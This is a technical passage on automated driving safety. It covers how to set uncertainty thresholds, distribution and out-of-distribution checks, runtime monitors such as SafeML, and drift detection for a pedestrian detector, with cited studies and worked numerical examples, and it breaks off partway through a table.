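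Taylor and colleagues offer a way to choose such thresholds. Suppose that avoiding one miss is worth λ false alarms, and that a box has probability *p* of being a real object. Ignoring the box costs λ × *p* on average, and acting on it costs 1 − *p*. Acting is therefore better if

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If a needless emergency stop is as bad as a miss, λ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Gentle braking does less harm, so the developer might accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss, which gives a threshold of 0.1. But the formula is only valid if the model's score matches the true probability. In night rain, where the average calibration error is 0.12, a box with a score of 0.1 might contain a pedestrian much more or much less often than one time in ten.

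In night rain, 27 pedestrians in 1,000 would trigger only the gentler response. The developer has to show in vehicle tests that this response is enough, add a radar to confirm doubtful boxes, or exclude night rain from the ODD. The last option uses a finding about uncertainty to change the specification. THI's *Focus area IV* describes a research programme at the technical university in Ingolstadt that has the same aim.

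At 60 km/h, an automated car that gives the driver five seconds to take over travels 83 m in that time, more than twice the detector's required range. A handover therefore comes too late when the uncertainty is about a pedestrian already in view. It can work for a condition that develops gradually, such as rain at dusk, if the car requests it before the detector's scores become unreliable.

### Testing a threshold in a new condition

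The developer picked these thresholds after looking at the results, so proving that they work requires new data. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) calculate that, at a 1% limit, choosing a threshold requires at least 299 independent units without an error, and testing it requires at least another 368. The test needs more units because they set a stricter error probability for it.

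Their experiment shows why the test has to cover each condition. They trained four networks to find cars in lidar data. To limit the share of wrong detections among those accepted, they rejected detections on which the networks disagreed too much or had too little confidence. They chose a threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and then used it unchanged in another, such as rain.

One threshold, chosen for a 10% limit on wrong detections in clear weather, let through 17% in rain. A developer who checked only the AUROC would have considered the threshold safe, because the AUROC rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.86. The uncertainty measure separated right from wrong detections about as well as in clear weather, but rain brought more wrong ones and spread them differently over the frames.

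At a limit of 1%, some thresholds still passed in the new condition, but only by rejecting at least 71% of the correct detections. Each rejected detection was of a real car, and the planning software would never have received it. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second target for missed objects. For an emergency brake, the second target matters more, because a rule that rejects every doubtful box would meet the first target while ignoring pedestrians.

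All these results depend on treating each lidar frame as independent, although neighbouring frames show the same cars. When Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead, only 5 of 240 comparisons were conclusive. The nuScenes validation data contains 150 sequences, about half the number needed just to choose a threshold at a 1% limit. The experiment shows plausible ways for a threshold to fail but cannot confirm the failures at the stated confidence. Patel and Jung suggest that a developer in this position treat the condition as unverified and record more sequences.

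The final step is to test the whole chain from the camera to the brakes. Tracking software can compensate for a single missed frame, but it can also add delay. If the braking logic waits for three consecutive detections at 30 frames per second, it can take up to 0.1 s, during which the car travels 1.7 m. A score that fluctuates around 0.1 could switch the gentle braking on and off. On a closed track, with a dummy pedestrian and artificial rain at night, engineers can measure when the brakes respond, where the car stops and how often it brakes without cause. They have to run the compressed version of the network on the car's own computer.

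### Confident errors on unfamiliar input

A model may be confidently wrong about something unfamiliar, which is when a warning would be most valuable. Good calibration does not prevent this. Suppose that 2% of the boxes with a score of 0.02 contain a person. These scores are perfectly calibrated even if most of those people are wheelchair users, and the car will still ignore them.

Disagreement between networks can reveal some of these errors, but five networks trained on the same images share any gaps in those images. If none of the images showed a wheelchair user, all five may agree that there is nobody on the road. They then produce no boxes to merge, so there is no spread to measure. Monte Carlo dropout has the same weakness, since all its variants come from one network.

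In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Average precision fell by up to 62.9% at night. The YOLO detectors had the lowest calibration error, while DETR, a transformer-based detector, kept only 69% of its clear-weather precision on average. The training and test images came from different datasets, so weather was not the only change. Still, the choice of network evidently affects how far confidence scores can be trusted on unfamiliar images, and developers can compare candidates this way before choosing one.

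Comparing inputs with the training data helps only if the inputs look different from that data. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested systems that decline to answer when they are uncertain, using requests to a digital assistant rather than driving data. When the requests looked the same but the correct answers had changed, the comparison gave no useful signal. With a 5% change, new labels restored most of the precision, but the system then answered only about half as many requests. With a 10% change, recalibration led the system to decline every request, which would make a braking system permanently unavailable.

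The developer can at least measure how often the uncertainty warning fails. One method is to train a copy of the detector without examples of a known group, such as people pushing prams, and count how many of them the copy misses without any sign of uncertainty. If it misses 30% this way, that figure is a rough estimate for groups that nobody thought to include, although those could be even harder to detect. For people in those groups, the car needs a signal that does not come from the detector's own scores, such as a radar echo or a comparison of the live image with a reference dataset.

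## Distribution checks: comparing data with what the model was built for

Engineers use the term "distribution checks" for three comparisons that take place at different times and call for different responses. One of them compares a live image with a reference dataset, and it can produce a warning even when the detector is confidently wrong.

| Comparison | When | What a mismatch means | What should follow |
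|---|---|---|---|
| Training data with the ODD | Before training | The model will meet conditions it has hardly seen | Record more data or narrow the ODD |
| Test data with training data | Before anyone relies on the test | The test measures a different mix of conditions from the one the model learned | Find the cause, then see which dataset is closer to the ODD |
| One live image with the training data | While the car is driving | The test results may not apply to this image | The car becomes more cautious and saves the recording |

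The ODD describes conditions but not how often they occur, so the developer first has to estimate their frequency, for example from weather records and traffic counts. In the coverage table for the invented detector, 1,645 of the 78,145 encounters (2.1%) come from night rain. Night rain makes up 4% of driving, so it is underrepresented in the data. An excess would usually be harmless, because a developer may have good reason to record more children at night than ordinary driving would supply.

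Test data and training data should differ a little, since they come from different districts, but a large difference needs an explanation. Suppose the test drives used a newer camera and the detector does badly on them. If the production cars will have the newer camera, the result is valid and the training data needs replacing. If they will have the old one, the developer has to repeat the test with that camera.

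*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses a traffic-sign detector for the European market to illustrate several reasons a model can fail on a live image. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that is common in the training data, and comparing the live image with that data will not catch this problem.

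The comparison will also accept fog, which the ODD excludes, if the training data includes foggy images by mistake. Where a map or a simple sensor can check a limit of the ODD directly, the car should use that check instead. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a component meant only for Germany. If half of all out-of-scope use happens abroad, and the car recognises 99% of those cases, checking its location catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use.

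### From images to features

A two-megapixel colour image consists of about six million numbers, and comparing them directly gives misleading results. A slight camera movement that shifts the image by one pixel changes the numbers along every edge, although the scene is the same. A child appearing 40 m away matters more but may change only about a thousandth of the numbers.

The developer therefore reduces each image to a smaller set of values. These can be scene labels, such as the weather, the time of day, the average brightness and the number of pedestrians. Labels are easy to interpret, but they cover only the properties somebody thought of. The developer can instead pass the image through a neural network and use the numbers from one of its inner layers, called features. Features can reflect properties that nobody labelled, but an engineer can't tell from a change in one of them what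 to record next.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, mostly used features (512 to 1,536 numbers per image) from large networks trained on broad image collections. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, took features from the driving network itself and averaged each one over the whole image. Averaging works for fog, which affects the whole image, but a small unfamiliar figure hardly changes the average. Calculating features for each detected box would help, but not when the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is then no box to use.

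### Comparing two datasets

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one quantity at a time, such as brightness. For each dataset A and B, let *F*(*x*) be the share of images with a brightness of at most *x*. The test uses the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max |F_A(x) − F_B(x)|

If 30% of the training images but 45% of the test images are darker than a certain level, *D* is at least 0.15.

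*D* depends on how many images differ and ignores how far apart they are. If 5% of the images darken by 10 grey levels, *D* can be 0.05, and it can also be 0.05 if they darken by 90. The Wasserstein distance adds up the whole area between the curves:

W = ∫ |F_A(x) − F_B(x)| dx

This is the average distance the values of one dataset would have to move to match those of the other. It is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 grey levels in the first case and 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 in the second.

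Like separate totals in a coverage table, tests of one quantity at a time can miss combinations such as children at night. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It needs a similarity function *k*, which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as their features move apart:

MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

If the average similarity is 0.60 within the training data, 0.62 within the test data and 0.55 between them, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. It would be close to 0 if the two distributions were identical. The result depends on how quickly the similarity function *k* falls with distance, so the developer has to set that rate before the comparison.

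A classifier can also compare the two datasets. The developer trains a small network to tell which dataset each image came from, then tests it on images from other drives. If the test uses equal numbers of images from each dataset, an accuracy near 50% means the network found no usable difference. If accuracy reaches 90%, the developer can look at the images the network sorted most confidently and often see the reason, which may be as trivial as a speck of dirt on one lens.

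### Why large samples exaggerate small differences

A statistical test asks whether chance alone could explain a difference. With *n* images in one dataset and *m* in the other, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test reports a significant difference at the 5% level if

D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

The limit is 0.19 for 100 images in each dataset and 0.0019 for a million in each. Suppose brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, has a standard deviation of 40 levels, and one dataset is 0.4 levels brighter on average. *D* is then about 0.004. A person couldn't see the difference and it is very unlikely to affect the detector, but with a million images it is highly statistically significant. With 100 images, the brightness would have to shift by about 19 levels to reach the limit.

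The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but frames from the same drive are not, so two datasets from the same city can differ "significantly" just because they contain different drives. A better procedure is to repeatedly swap whole drives between the datasets at random and recalculate the distance, to see how large it gets by chance. An engineer who tests 768 features separately at the 5% level will also find about 38 that appear to differ even when nothing has changed.

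The acceptance criterion should therefore limit the size of the difference. A developer might allow a Wasserstein distance of up to five grey levels, after confirming that the miss rate stays the same over that range.

### The distance of a single image

A single live image has no distribution of its own, so the car calculates how far its features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance measures this from the average:

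d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here *z* is the list of features of the new image, *μ* is their average over the training data, and *Σ* describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations between *z* and *μ*.

This works poorly if the familiar images form separate groups, such as day and night, because the average may lie in the empty space between them. A nearest-neighbour method instead measures the distance to similar training images. Schmidt and colleagues use the distance to the 50th nearest. For a million training images with 768 features each, the car would have to store about 3 GB. A density model needs less storage. It learns which regions of the feature space are crowded with training images and gives a low score to an image in an empty region.

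### SafeML

SafeML, a method that the research institute Fraunhofer IESE helped to develop, applies two-sample distances while the system is running. It compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data and does not need access to the inside of the model. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, describe how to set it up. The design phase has four steps:

1. The developer calculates how many inputs a batch needs for the method to detect a difference of a given size.
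2. The developer trains the model and stores the distribution of each feature, for each class, in a sample of the training data.
3. The model processes the test data. The distance between the inputs it gets wrong and the stored sample becomes the first threshold.
4. The developer adjusts the threshold in simulation, weighing false alarms against missed problems.

At runtime, the software fills a buffer with inputs, calculates their distribution and measures its distance from the stored one. If the distance is below the threshold, the system uses the model's output. If it is slightly above, the system can collect more data, and if it is far above, the system takes a planned action such as calling an operator.

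Farhad and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator, with a model that classified driving as safe, moderate or dangerous. They calculated that they needed 91 inputs per batch and added a safety margin to reach 120 frames, or four seconds at 30 frames per second. With one type of model, the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from the training data was 0.019 for correctly classified inputs and 0.083 for misclassified ones. But the team tested the alarms only on batches where the model's classifications were either 80% right or entirely wrong, which leaves out the difficult cases in between. Alarms were also much less reliable for the dangerous driving profile.

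Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components* (2024) applies the same method to a person detector. Artificially corrupted photographs were clearly further from the training data than ordinary test photographs. This confirms that the distance responds to corruption, but not that it rises when the detector misses more people.

SafeML's need for a batch of frames limits its use with the pedestrian detector. Collecting 120 frames at 10 frames per second takes 12 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 200 m. SafeML could therefore warn of thickening fog but not of an unusual pedestrian ahead. The frames in a batch also all show one street, so even on an ordinary street the batch will nearly always differ from training data recorded on hundreds of streets. A sensible threshold would come from many short clips of familiar driving. *Q-SafeML* (2025), an extension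 of the method, still lists choosing the threshold as a challenge.

### Results on driving data

Researchers usually test single-image checks by mixing familiar and unfamiliar images. Keser and colleagues took their familiar images from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. They set the threshold so that the check accepted 95% of these images, then measured the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. This share is called FPR95, and lower is better.

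| Method | Real objects left on the road | Objects edited into images | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the driving network (entropy) | 88% | 86% | 90% | 86% |
| Nearest neighbours in the driving network's features | 78% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| Size of the network's gradients (GradNorm) | 43% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Large pre-trained network with a density model | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

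The last method is impressive, but it did less well on real rain than on artificial rain, accepting 35% of the unfamiliar images. The artificial rain put visible drops on the lens, while the real images showed only a wet scene. The results for objects may also overstate its performance. The images with real objects show different streets, and editing can leave traces, so the check may have reacted to something besides the object.

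The ranking of methods is also unstable. In this benchmark, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.42 on artificial rain, which is worse than guessing. Schmidt and colleagues used a different driving network and different artificial rain, and their nearest-neighbour method reached 0.99. It also reached at least 0.99 on Indian roads and in real bad weather. Averaging the network's own uncertainty over the image gave an AUROC of only 0.10 on Indian roads for one network, so that network was usually more certain about Indian streets than about the German ones it knew. A developer evidently cannot choose a method from published tables and has to test it with the actual network and camera.

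Fog was the hardest condition for the nearest-neighbour method, with an AUROC of 0.85. Schmidt and colleagues tested three fog densities, with visibility of roughly 600, 300 and 150 m. As the fog thickened, the check's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.87 and then 0.99, while the driving network's accuracy, measured by how well its outlines matched the true ones, fell from 75.8 to 73.6 and then 68.5. They conclude that light fog is hard to detect but does little harm. This is encouraging, but the outline score covers the whole scene, so large areas such as road and buildings could hide a loss of small, distant pedestrians.

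Other benchmarks test whether unfamiliar objects within a scene are detected. *ALOOD* (2026) uses lidar data from nuScenes, treats nine rare classes as unfamiliar and trains only on scenes without them. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses five benchmarks that label unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel, including animals and debris on the road. Pixel benchmarks usually fix the share of unfamiliar pixels caught at 95% and measure the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged, which reverses the meaning of FPR95. An acceptance criterion should therefore state both rates in words.

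### 1,800 alarms an hour

A check that accepts 95% of familiar images raises a false alarm on the other 5%. At 10 frames per second, that is about one false alarm every two seconds.

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the check catches 95% of those. The car then meets 3.6 unfamiliar frames an hour and flags 3.42 of them. The share of alarms that are correct is

3.42 / (3.42 + 1,800) ≈ 0.0019

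or about 0.2%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%, roughly one familiar frame in 10,500.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the car responds. If the car switched off emergency braking at every alarm, the driver would lose that protection for one frame in twenty, usually for no reason. Slowing down at every alarm would be no better, because the car would slow every two seconds. Warnings have to be rare to be useful, so the developer should limit false warnings per hour of driving instead of per image. To show with 95% confidence that the car gives fewer than one false warning in ten hours, the developer needs about 30 hours of representative driving without a false warning.

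The other rate in the calculation, the 95% of unfamiliar frames caught, is much harder to establish. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* points out that nobody has a representative collection of everything a model was not built for. So the developer can measure false alarms on ordinary drives, but can measure detection only for the kinds of unfamiliar input that someone chose to include in the test.

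### Grouping frames over time

One remedy is to warn only when several frames in a row look unfamiliar. If false alarms were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million, and the car would give about one false warning every 89 hours.

Real false alarms are not independent, because low sun or an unusual tunnel can affect every frame for several seconds. Suppose the 1,800 flagged frames come in runs that average 50 frames, which makes 36 runs an hour. If the run lengths vary at random around that average, about 33 of the runs last at least five frames, so the rule of five in a row removes only about three.

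Truly unfamiliar frames also come in runs. One unfamiliar frame in 10,000 could mean a single event of 36 frames every ten hours. The car would give about 330 false warnings in that time, so even if it catches the event, only about 0.3% of its warnings are correct. Grouping frames mainly removes isolated false flags. To remove long runs of them, the developer has to find the cause, add such scenes to the reference data, and test that the detector handles them.

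Waiting for five frames also takes half a second, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 8.3 m. The developer can use a long window for the weather and a short one for objects in the car's path. A false alarm from the short window should lead only to a mild response, such as pre-charging the brakes.

### Unfamiliar but correct, familiar but wrong

Even a perfect distribution check can raise an alarm when the detector is right and stay silent when it is wrong. If a person in an inflatable dinosaur costume crosses the road, the check would raise an alarm because the image resembles nothing in the training data, even if the detector finds the person. If the detector misses someone in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge, the check would stay silent because the training data is full of such scenes.

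The table shows how this could look over 10,000 invented encounters.

| Image | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 90 | 10 |
| Familiar | 9,860 | 40 |

The detector misses 10% of the pedestrians in unfamiliar images and 0.4% in familiar ones. It is about 25 times as likely to miss a pedestrian in an unfamiliar image, so the check clearly measures something relevant. But the check catches only 10 of the 50 misses, because the other 40 occur in familiar images, which are much more common.

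Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found the same effect with small photographs of objects, animals and house numbers. They simulated a perfect check by using the known origin of each image. In most of the tests with new kinds of object, more than 7% of the model's errors still went undetected, and the share was larger when familiar objects appeared in altered images. They also show that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images can be arbitrary. When they doubled the brightness of one image collection, the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so it was still right about most of the images, even though many people would call them unfamiliar.

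Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge a monitor by the model errors it catches. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts this criterion, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats it as a refinement of the older criterion for aircraft landing by camera. Developers can also improve a monitor by removing from its reference data the training images that the model gets wrong. In one experiment, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no increase in false alarms.

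In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) apply a similar criterion to a network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor. The check should raise an alarm only for disturbances that push the network's error beyond 3°. They tried four methods, including the Mahalanobis distance. The best method depended on the disturbance, and none met the goal for every disturbance. They recommend combining such checks with other monitors in the system.

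Judging by errors is the better test for an emergency brake, but familiarity still matters because the errors available for the test come from situations that the developer has already recorded and labelled. If the detector recognises one person in a costume, it may still miss the next one, and the safety case has no evidence for either. The car should keep the detection, since discarding it would mean missing a pedestrian, and save the images for labelling.

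The car needs a different kind of check for a pedestrian the network misses, such as a person by a hedge. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes looking inside the network for the meaningful features its answer should depend on, and discarding the answer if they are absent. This makes sense for an aircraft approaching a runway, because the runway should be in the picture. It would probably transfer poorly to pedestrians, because the network's internal features may be the same when it misses someone as when the road is empty.

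A second sensor is more promising. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) distinguish a situation monitor, which checks whether the surroundings match those considered in development, from a function monitor, which checks the output. Their function monitor calculates a safety zone from the car's speed and steering, and compares the objects that a camera and a lidar detect inside it. A lidar supplies its own light, so it may well detect the person in the dark coat. A disagreement between the sensors shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is right, and if both miss the person, the monitor raises no alarm. Aslam and colleagues have tested the monitor only on a model car in a laboratory, so its false-alarm rate in traffic is unknown.

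## Drift validation: testing the response to a changing road

In drift validation, the developer deliberately changes the data before release, then measures how many more pedestrians the detector misses and how long it takes anyone to notice. A distribution check can show that new images differ from the reference data, but not how many more pedestrians the detector will miss as a result. After release, the developer keeps measuring with data from cars on the road.

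### Three kinds of drift

Covariate drift is a change in the inputs a model receives, while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. *Integration of Computer Vision with Adaptive Control for Autonomous Driving Using ADORE* (Ahammed, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of traffic signs, which look different in fog but keep their meaning. For the pedestrian detector, the change could be a winter in which many people wear long dark coats, or a lens that slowly clouds over.

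Prior drift is a change in how often each class occurs, while the members of each class look the same. A new tram stop, for example, brings more pedestrians to a street. This can make the detector's scores inaccurate even though it was trained on thousands of similar people. Suppose half of the vague upright shapes with a score of 0.5 are people and half are posts. If people become twice as common and posts do not, two out of three such shapes are people, but the detector still scores them 0.5.

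Concept drift changes the correct answer for the same input. Suppose a new regulation requires emergency brakes to treat a person on an electric scooter as a pedestrian. A picture of a rider looks the same as before, but its old label, "not a pedestrian", is now wrong. Ahammed and colleagues give the example of pedestrians who start to cross the street in less predictable ways. This is a better example for software that forecasts where a person will walk than for a detector, because a picture of someone crossing in an unusual place still shows a pedestrian.

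### Testing the model and testing the alarm

The developer has to test the model and the drift alarm separately, because either can fail while the other works. A new camera with slightly warmer colours might set off the alarm without causing any additional missed detections. Reflective school bags might cause the model to make errors but change the images too little to set off the alarm.

The developer tests the model by comparing its miss rate on labelled images from before and after the change. For the alarm, the developer runs the monitor on a long sequence of drives in which a change begins on a known day, and notes when the alarm comes and what people do about it.

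The acceptable delay depends on how much harm the drift does before anyone reacts. Suppose the cars in a fleet meet a million pedestrians a week and a drift raises the miss rate by 0.45 percentage points. The fleet then misses 4,500 more pedestrians every week. The driver will brake for nearly all of them, but a delay of ten weeks still means 45,000 more occasions on which the emergency brake could not have helped. To keep that total the same, a drift that causes ten times as many extra misses must trigger an alarm in a tenth of the time.

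### Injecting a change with a known start

In ordinary recordings nobody knows exactly when a drift began, so nobody can measure how late an alarm was. The usual solution is to insert the drift artificially. For the pedestrian detector, the procedure could have four steps:

1. The developer lists plausible changes, using the hazard analysis, the seasons, the ageing of the camera and news of planned roadworks or new kinds of vehicle.
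2. The developer takes recorded drives that contain no known drift and inserts one change, of known size, from a chosen day onwards.
3. The monitor processes the whole sequence. The developer records the delay between the start of the change and the first alarm, the number of alarms before the change, and the miss rate on both sides of it.
4. The developer triggers the planned response, such as restricting the function or ordering new recordings, and checks that it happens and that it brings the miss rate back down.

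One injection gives only one delay, so the developer repeats the procedure with different drives and start dates. The table shows invented results. The third column gives the extra misses once the change is complete.

| Change | Method of injection | Extra misses | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lens clouds over six months (covariate) | Add blur that increases daily | 1.2 points | 9 weeks |
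| More people drive at night (covariate) | Replace daytime drives with night drives | 0.45 points | 1 week |
| Schools open along many routes (prior) | Add recorded encounters with children | 0.1 points | 2 weeks |
| Scooter riders count as pedestrians (concept) | Relabel the riders | 3 points | No alarm |

The result in the last row is expected, because relabelling does not change the images and a monitor that checks only images cannot respond to it. The developer can learn of such a change from a new regulation, or from people who label a new sample of images under the current rules.

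Klöss and colleagues describe three tools that the AutoDevSafeOps project built for drift validation. The first injects drift into a dataset, for instance by imitating flipped bits or a failed sensor. The second contains five detection methods, and the third is a dashboard that displays the drifts they found next to the actual ones. The team trained the detection methods on data from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and treats them as models that can also deteriorate and need retraining.

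The tools work on time series, such as sensor readings, not on images. To use them for the pedestrian detector, a developer would first have to turn the images into a series of numbers, such as the weekly share of night frames, the average brightness or the number of boxes per kilometre. The tools cannot detect changes that these numbers do not capture.

### The Hellinger-distance detector

One of the five methods is the Hellinger Distance Drift Detection Method. The Hellinger distance compares how two datasets spread over the same set of bins. If *p_i* is the share of the reference data in bin *i* and *q_i* is the share of the new data, then

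H = √( ½ × Σ (√p_i − √q_i)² )

The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if no bin contains data from both datasets. The square roots give more weight to changes in small bins, so a bin that grows from 1% to 2% adds more to the distance than one that grows from 50% to 51%.

Suppose night frames rise from 10% to 25% of the detector's images. There are two bins, night and day:

H = √( ½ × [(√0.10 − √0.25)² + (√0.90 − √0.75)²] ) = √( ½ × [0.0338 + 0.0068] ) ≈ 0.14

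Suppose also that an early version of the detector misses 4% of pedestrians at night, which is well over the limit, and 1% by day. If encounters follow the same split as the frames, the total miss rate rises from

0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.3%

to

0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 1% = 1.75%

The detector misses more people because it spends more time operating at night, when it was already weak. It has not become worse in either condition, so the useful response is to improve its performance at night.

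The developer could not have worked out the change in miss rate from the distance alone. If night frames fell from 25% to 10%, the distance would again be 0.14, but the miss rate would drop. The distance would also be 0.14 if red cars rose from 10% to 25% of traffic, which should not affect how often the system misses pedestrians. The developer therefore has to connect each distance to a miss rate. In this example, the total miss rate reaches 1.5% when night frames make up one sixth of the data, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.07. An alarm limit of 0.07 would warn the developer before the total exceeds 1.5%.

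The detection method adds a rule for setting the limit automatically. It handles the data in batches, for example one per week:

1. It divides each feature into bins and calculates the Hellinger distance between the new batch and the reference data. If there are several features, it averages their distances.
2. It subtracts the previous batch's distance from this one.
3. It compares the size of this change with the earlier changes. The limit is their average plus a chosen multiple of their standard deviation.
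4. If the change exceeds the limit, the method reports drift and makes the new batch the reference. Otherwise it adds the new batch to the existing reference.

Suppose a fleet supplies 5,000 drives a week, and the distance changes by an average of 0.004 from one week to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If the limit is set three standard deviations above the average, it is 0.004 + 3 × 0.002 = 0.010. If the share of night frames then jumps from 10% to 25% within a week, the distance changes by more than ten times the limit, and the alarm goes off at once.

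The method can miss a slow change. If the share of night frames grows by a quarter of a percentage point a week, each week's increase adds less than 0.003 to the distance. After 60 weeks the share has reached 25%, quite possibly without an alarm. The method also adds every week without an alarm to its reference, so the reference shifts with the data. A gradually clouding lens can go undetected in the same way. The developer should therefore keep a second reference that never changes and set a fixed limit on the distance from it, such as the 0.07 above.

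Replacing the reference after an alarm also means that a busy team that dismisses the alarm will get no reminder, because the changed road has become the new reference.

Small batches cause false alarms. Suppose 10% of all drives take place at night and each batch contains 20 drives. About one batch in 23 will contain five or more night drives by chance, which looks like a rise to at least 25%. With weekly batches, that happens about twice a year. With batches of 200 drives, a rise that large almost never appears by chance, but a developer who receives 20 drives a week needs ten weeks to collect a batch. Recording from more cars is the only way to get both a short delay and few false alarms.

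The developer could measure the miss rate directly instead of relying on distances, but that would take far more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.3% to 1.75% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 11,600 labelled encounters from before the change and as many from after it.

### Four other detectors

The other four methods in the AutoDevSafeOps tool also compare new data with old and do not need correct answers.

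| Method | What it compares | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence Distribution Batch Detection | The spread of the model's own confidence scores | Errors that the model makes with its usual confidence |
| PCA-based change detection | The data along the few directions in which it varies most | A change along a direction in which the data used to vary little |
| kdq-tree | The number of points in each cell of a space that a tree has divided up | Small changes when many features leave most cells almost empty |
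| Nearest Neighbor Density Variation Identification | Whether old and new points mix evenly in each small neighbourhood | Changes too slight to show among the nearest points |

The kdq-tree and the nearest-neighbour method use several features together, so they can detect a shortage of children at night that separate distances for age and lighting would miss. The confidence method takes the least extra work for the pedestrian detector, because the scores already exist. But it also relies most on the detector's own scores to reveal its errors, and a missed pedestrian has no score.

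### The Siegen traffic-sign experiments

Researchers at the University of Siegen, a partner in AutoDevSafeOps, tested how a learned model performs under drift (Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues, 2024, *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System*). They trained two versions of YOLO, a fast and widely used object detector, to find speed-limit and stop signs in images from CARLA. The original version learned from images with good visibility, and for the other they added images with fog, rain, low sun, darkness and signs turned at odd angles.

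| Model | Training images | Precision on validation images | Precision on drifted test images | Recall on drifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,613 | 98.99% | 58.27% | 55.62% |
| Trained on drifted images too | 4,296 | 98.27% | 97.50% | 96.87% |

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the model finds. Both versions looked excellent in validation, although each used its own set of images. On the drifted test images, the original version missed nearly half of the signs.

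The experiment is a good demonstration that a high validation score is a poor guide to performance under drift, but its numbers are weak evidence. The test set apparently had only 32 images, four for each of eight signs. If the second version found 31 of the 32 signs, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 84% to almost 100%. The difference between the two versions is probably too large to be luck, but its exact size is uncertain, especially as one of the published scores cannot be right. The original version's average precision on the test images is 38.0 under a lenient rule for matching boxes and 40.0 when averaged over that rule and stricter ones, but including the stricter rules should lower the score.

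The second version also had 2.7 times as many training images, so some of its advantage may come from the extra images and not from the drift in them. A third version, trained on 4,296 images in good visibility, would have separated the two explanations. The test images came from the same simulator and had the same kinds of drift as the second version's training images. The result shows that a model can learn to handle changes that the developer has foreseen.

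Hossain and colleagues later raised this last objection themselves, and in their 2025 follow-up they kept all the drifted images out of training. In that experiment, described earlier, YOLO's accuracy fell to 81%, while that of a second, smaller network fell only to 95%. The researchers then combined the two networks to test a drift alarm as well as the model. The smaller network checks how YOLO has classified each sign. If the two disagree, the system treats this as evidence of drift and switches to a safe state until it receives a reset signal.

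The combined system scored 97.2% on the drifted images. It takes about 31 ms per image, compared with YOLO's 2.4 ms, but is still just fast enough for 30 frames per second. The networks disagreed on 120 of the 600 drifted images by the paper's count, so one image in five would have sent the car into its safe state despite the high score. The true number of disagreements may be higher. If YOLO was wrong on 112 images and the second network on 29, with two errors in common, they should have disagreed on 137.

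The arrangement works better for misread signs than for missed pedestrians. When YOLO detects nothing, the system moves on to the next image, so the second network never receives what YOLO missed.

Ahammed and colleagues then connected the detector trained on drifted images to driving software in the simulator. In fog, the car detected a 30 km/h sign and slowed from 40 to 25 km/h in about two seconds. In clear weather, it detected a 90 km/h sign and sped up from 49 to 80 km/h in under five seconds. The vehicle's commands followed the detections within half a second. This test suits step 4 of the procedure because it includes the vehicle's response. However, it covers only one scenario, and because the signs differed between fog and clear weather, it does not show whether fog delayed the reaction.

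### From the simulator to a real road

All the Siegen images are simulated, and results on real roads give reason for caution. Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, recorded 32 km of driving through highway roadworks in Germany, by day and at night. They also built similar roadworks in CARLA, with cones, barriers and signs that follow the rules of six countries or regions. They trained the same detectors on different data and tested them on the real recordings. The table gives the daytime average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

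| Training data | Camera-only detector | Lidar-only detector |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated roadworks | 1 | 13 |
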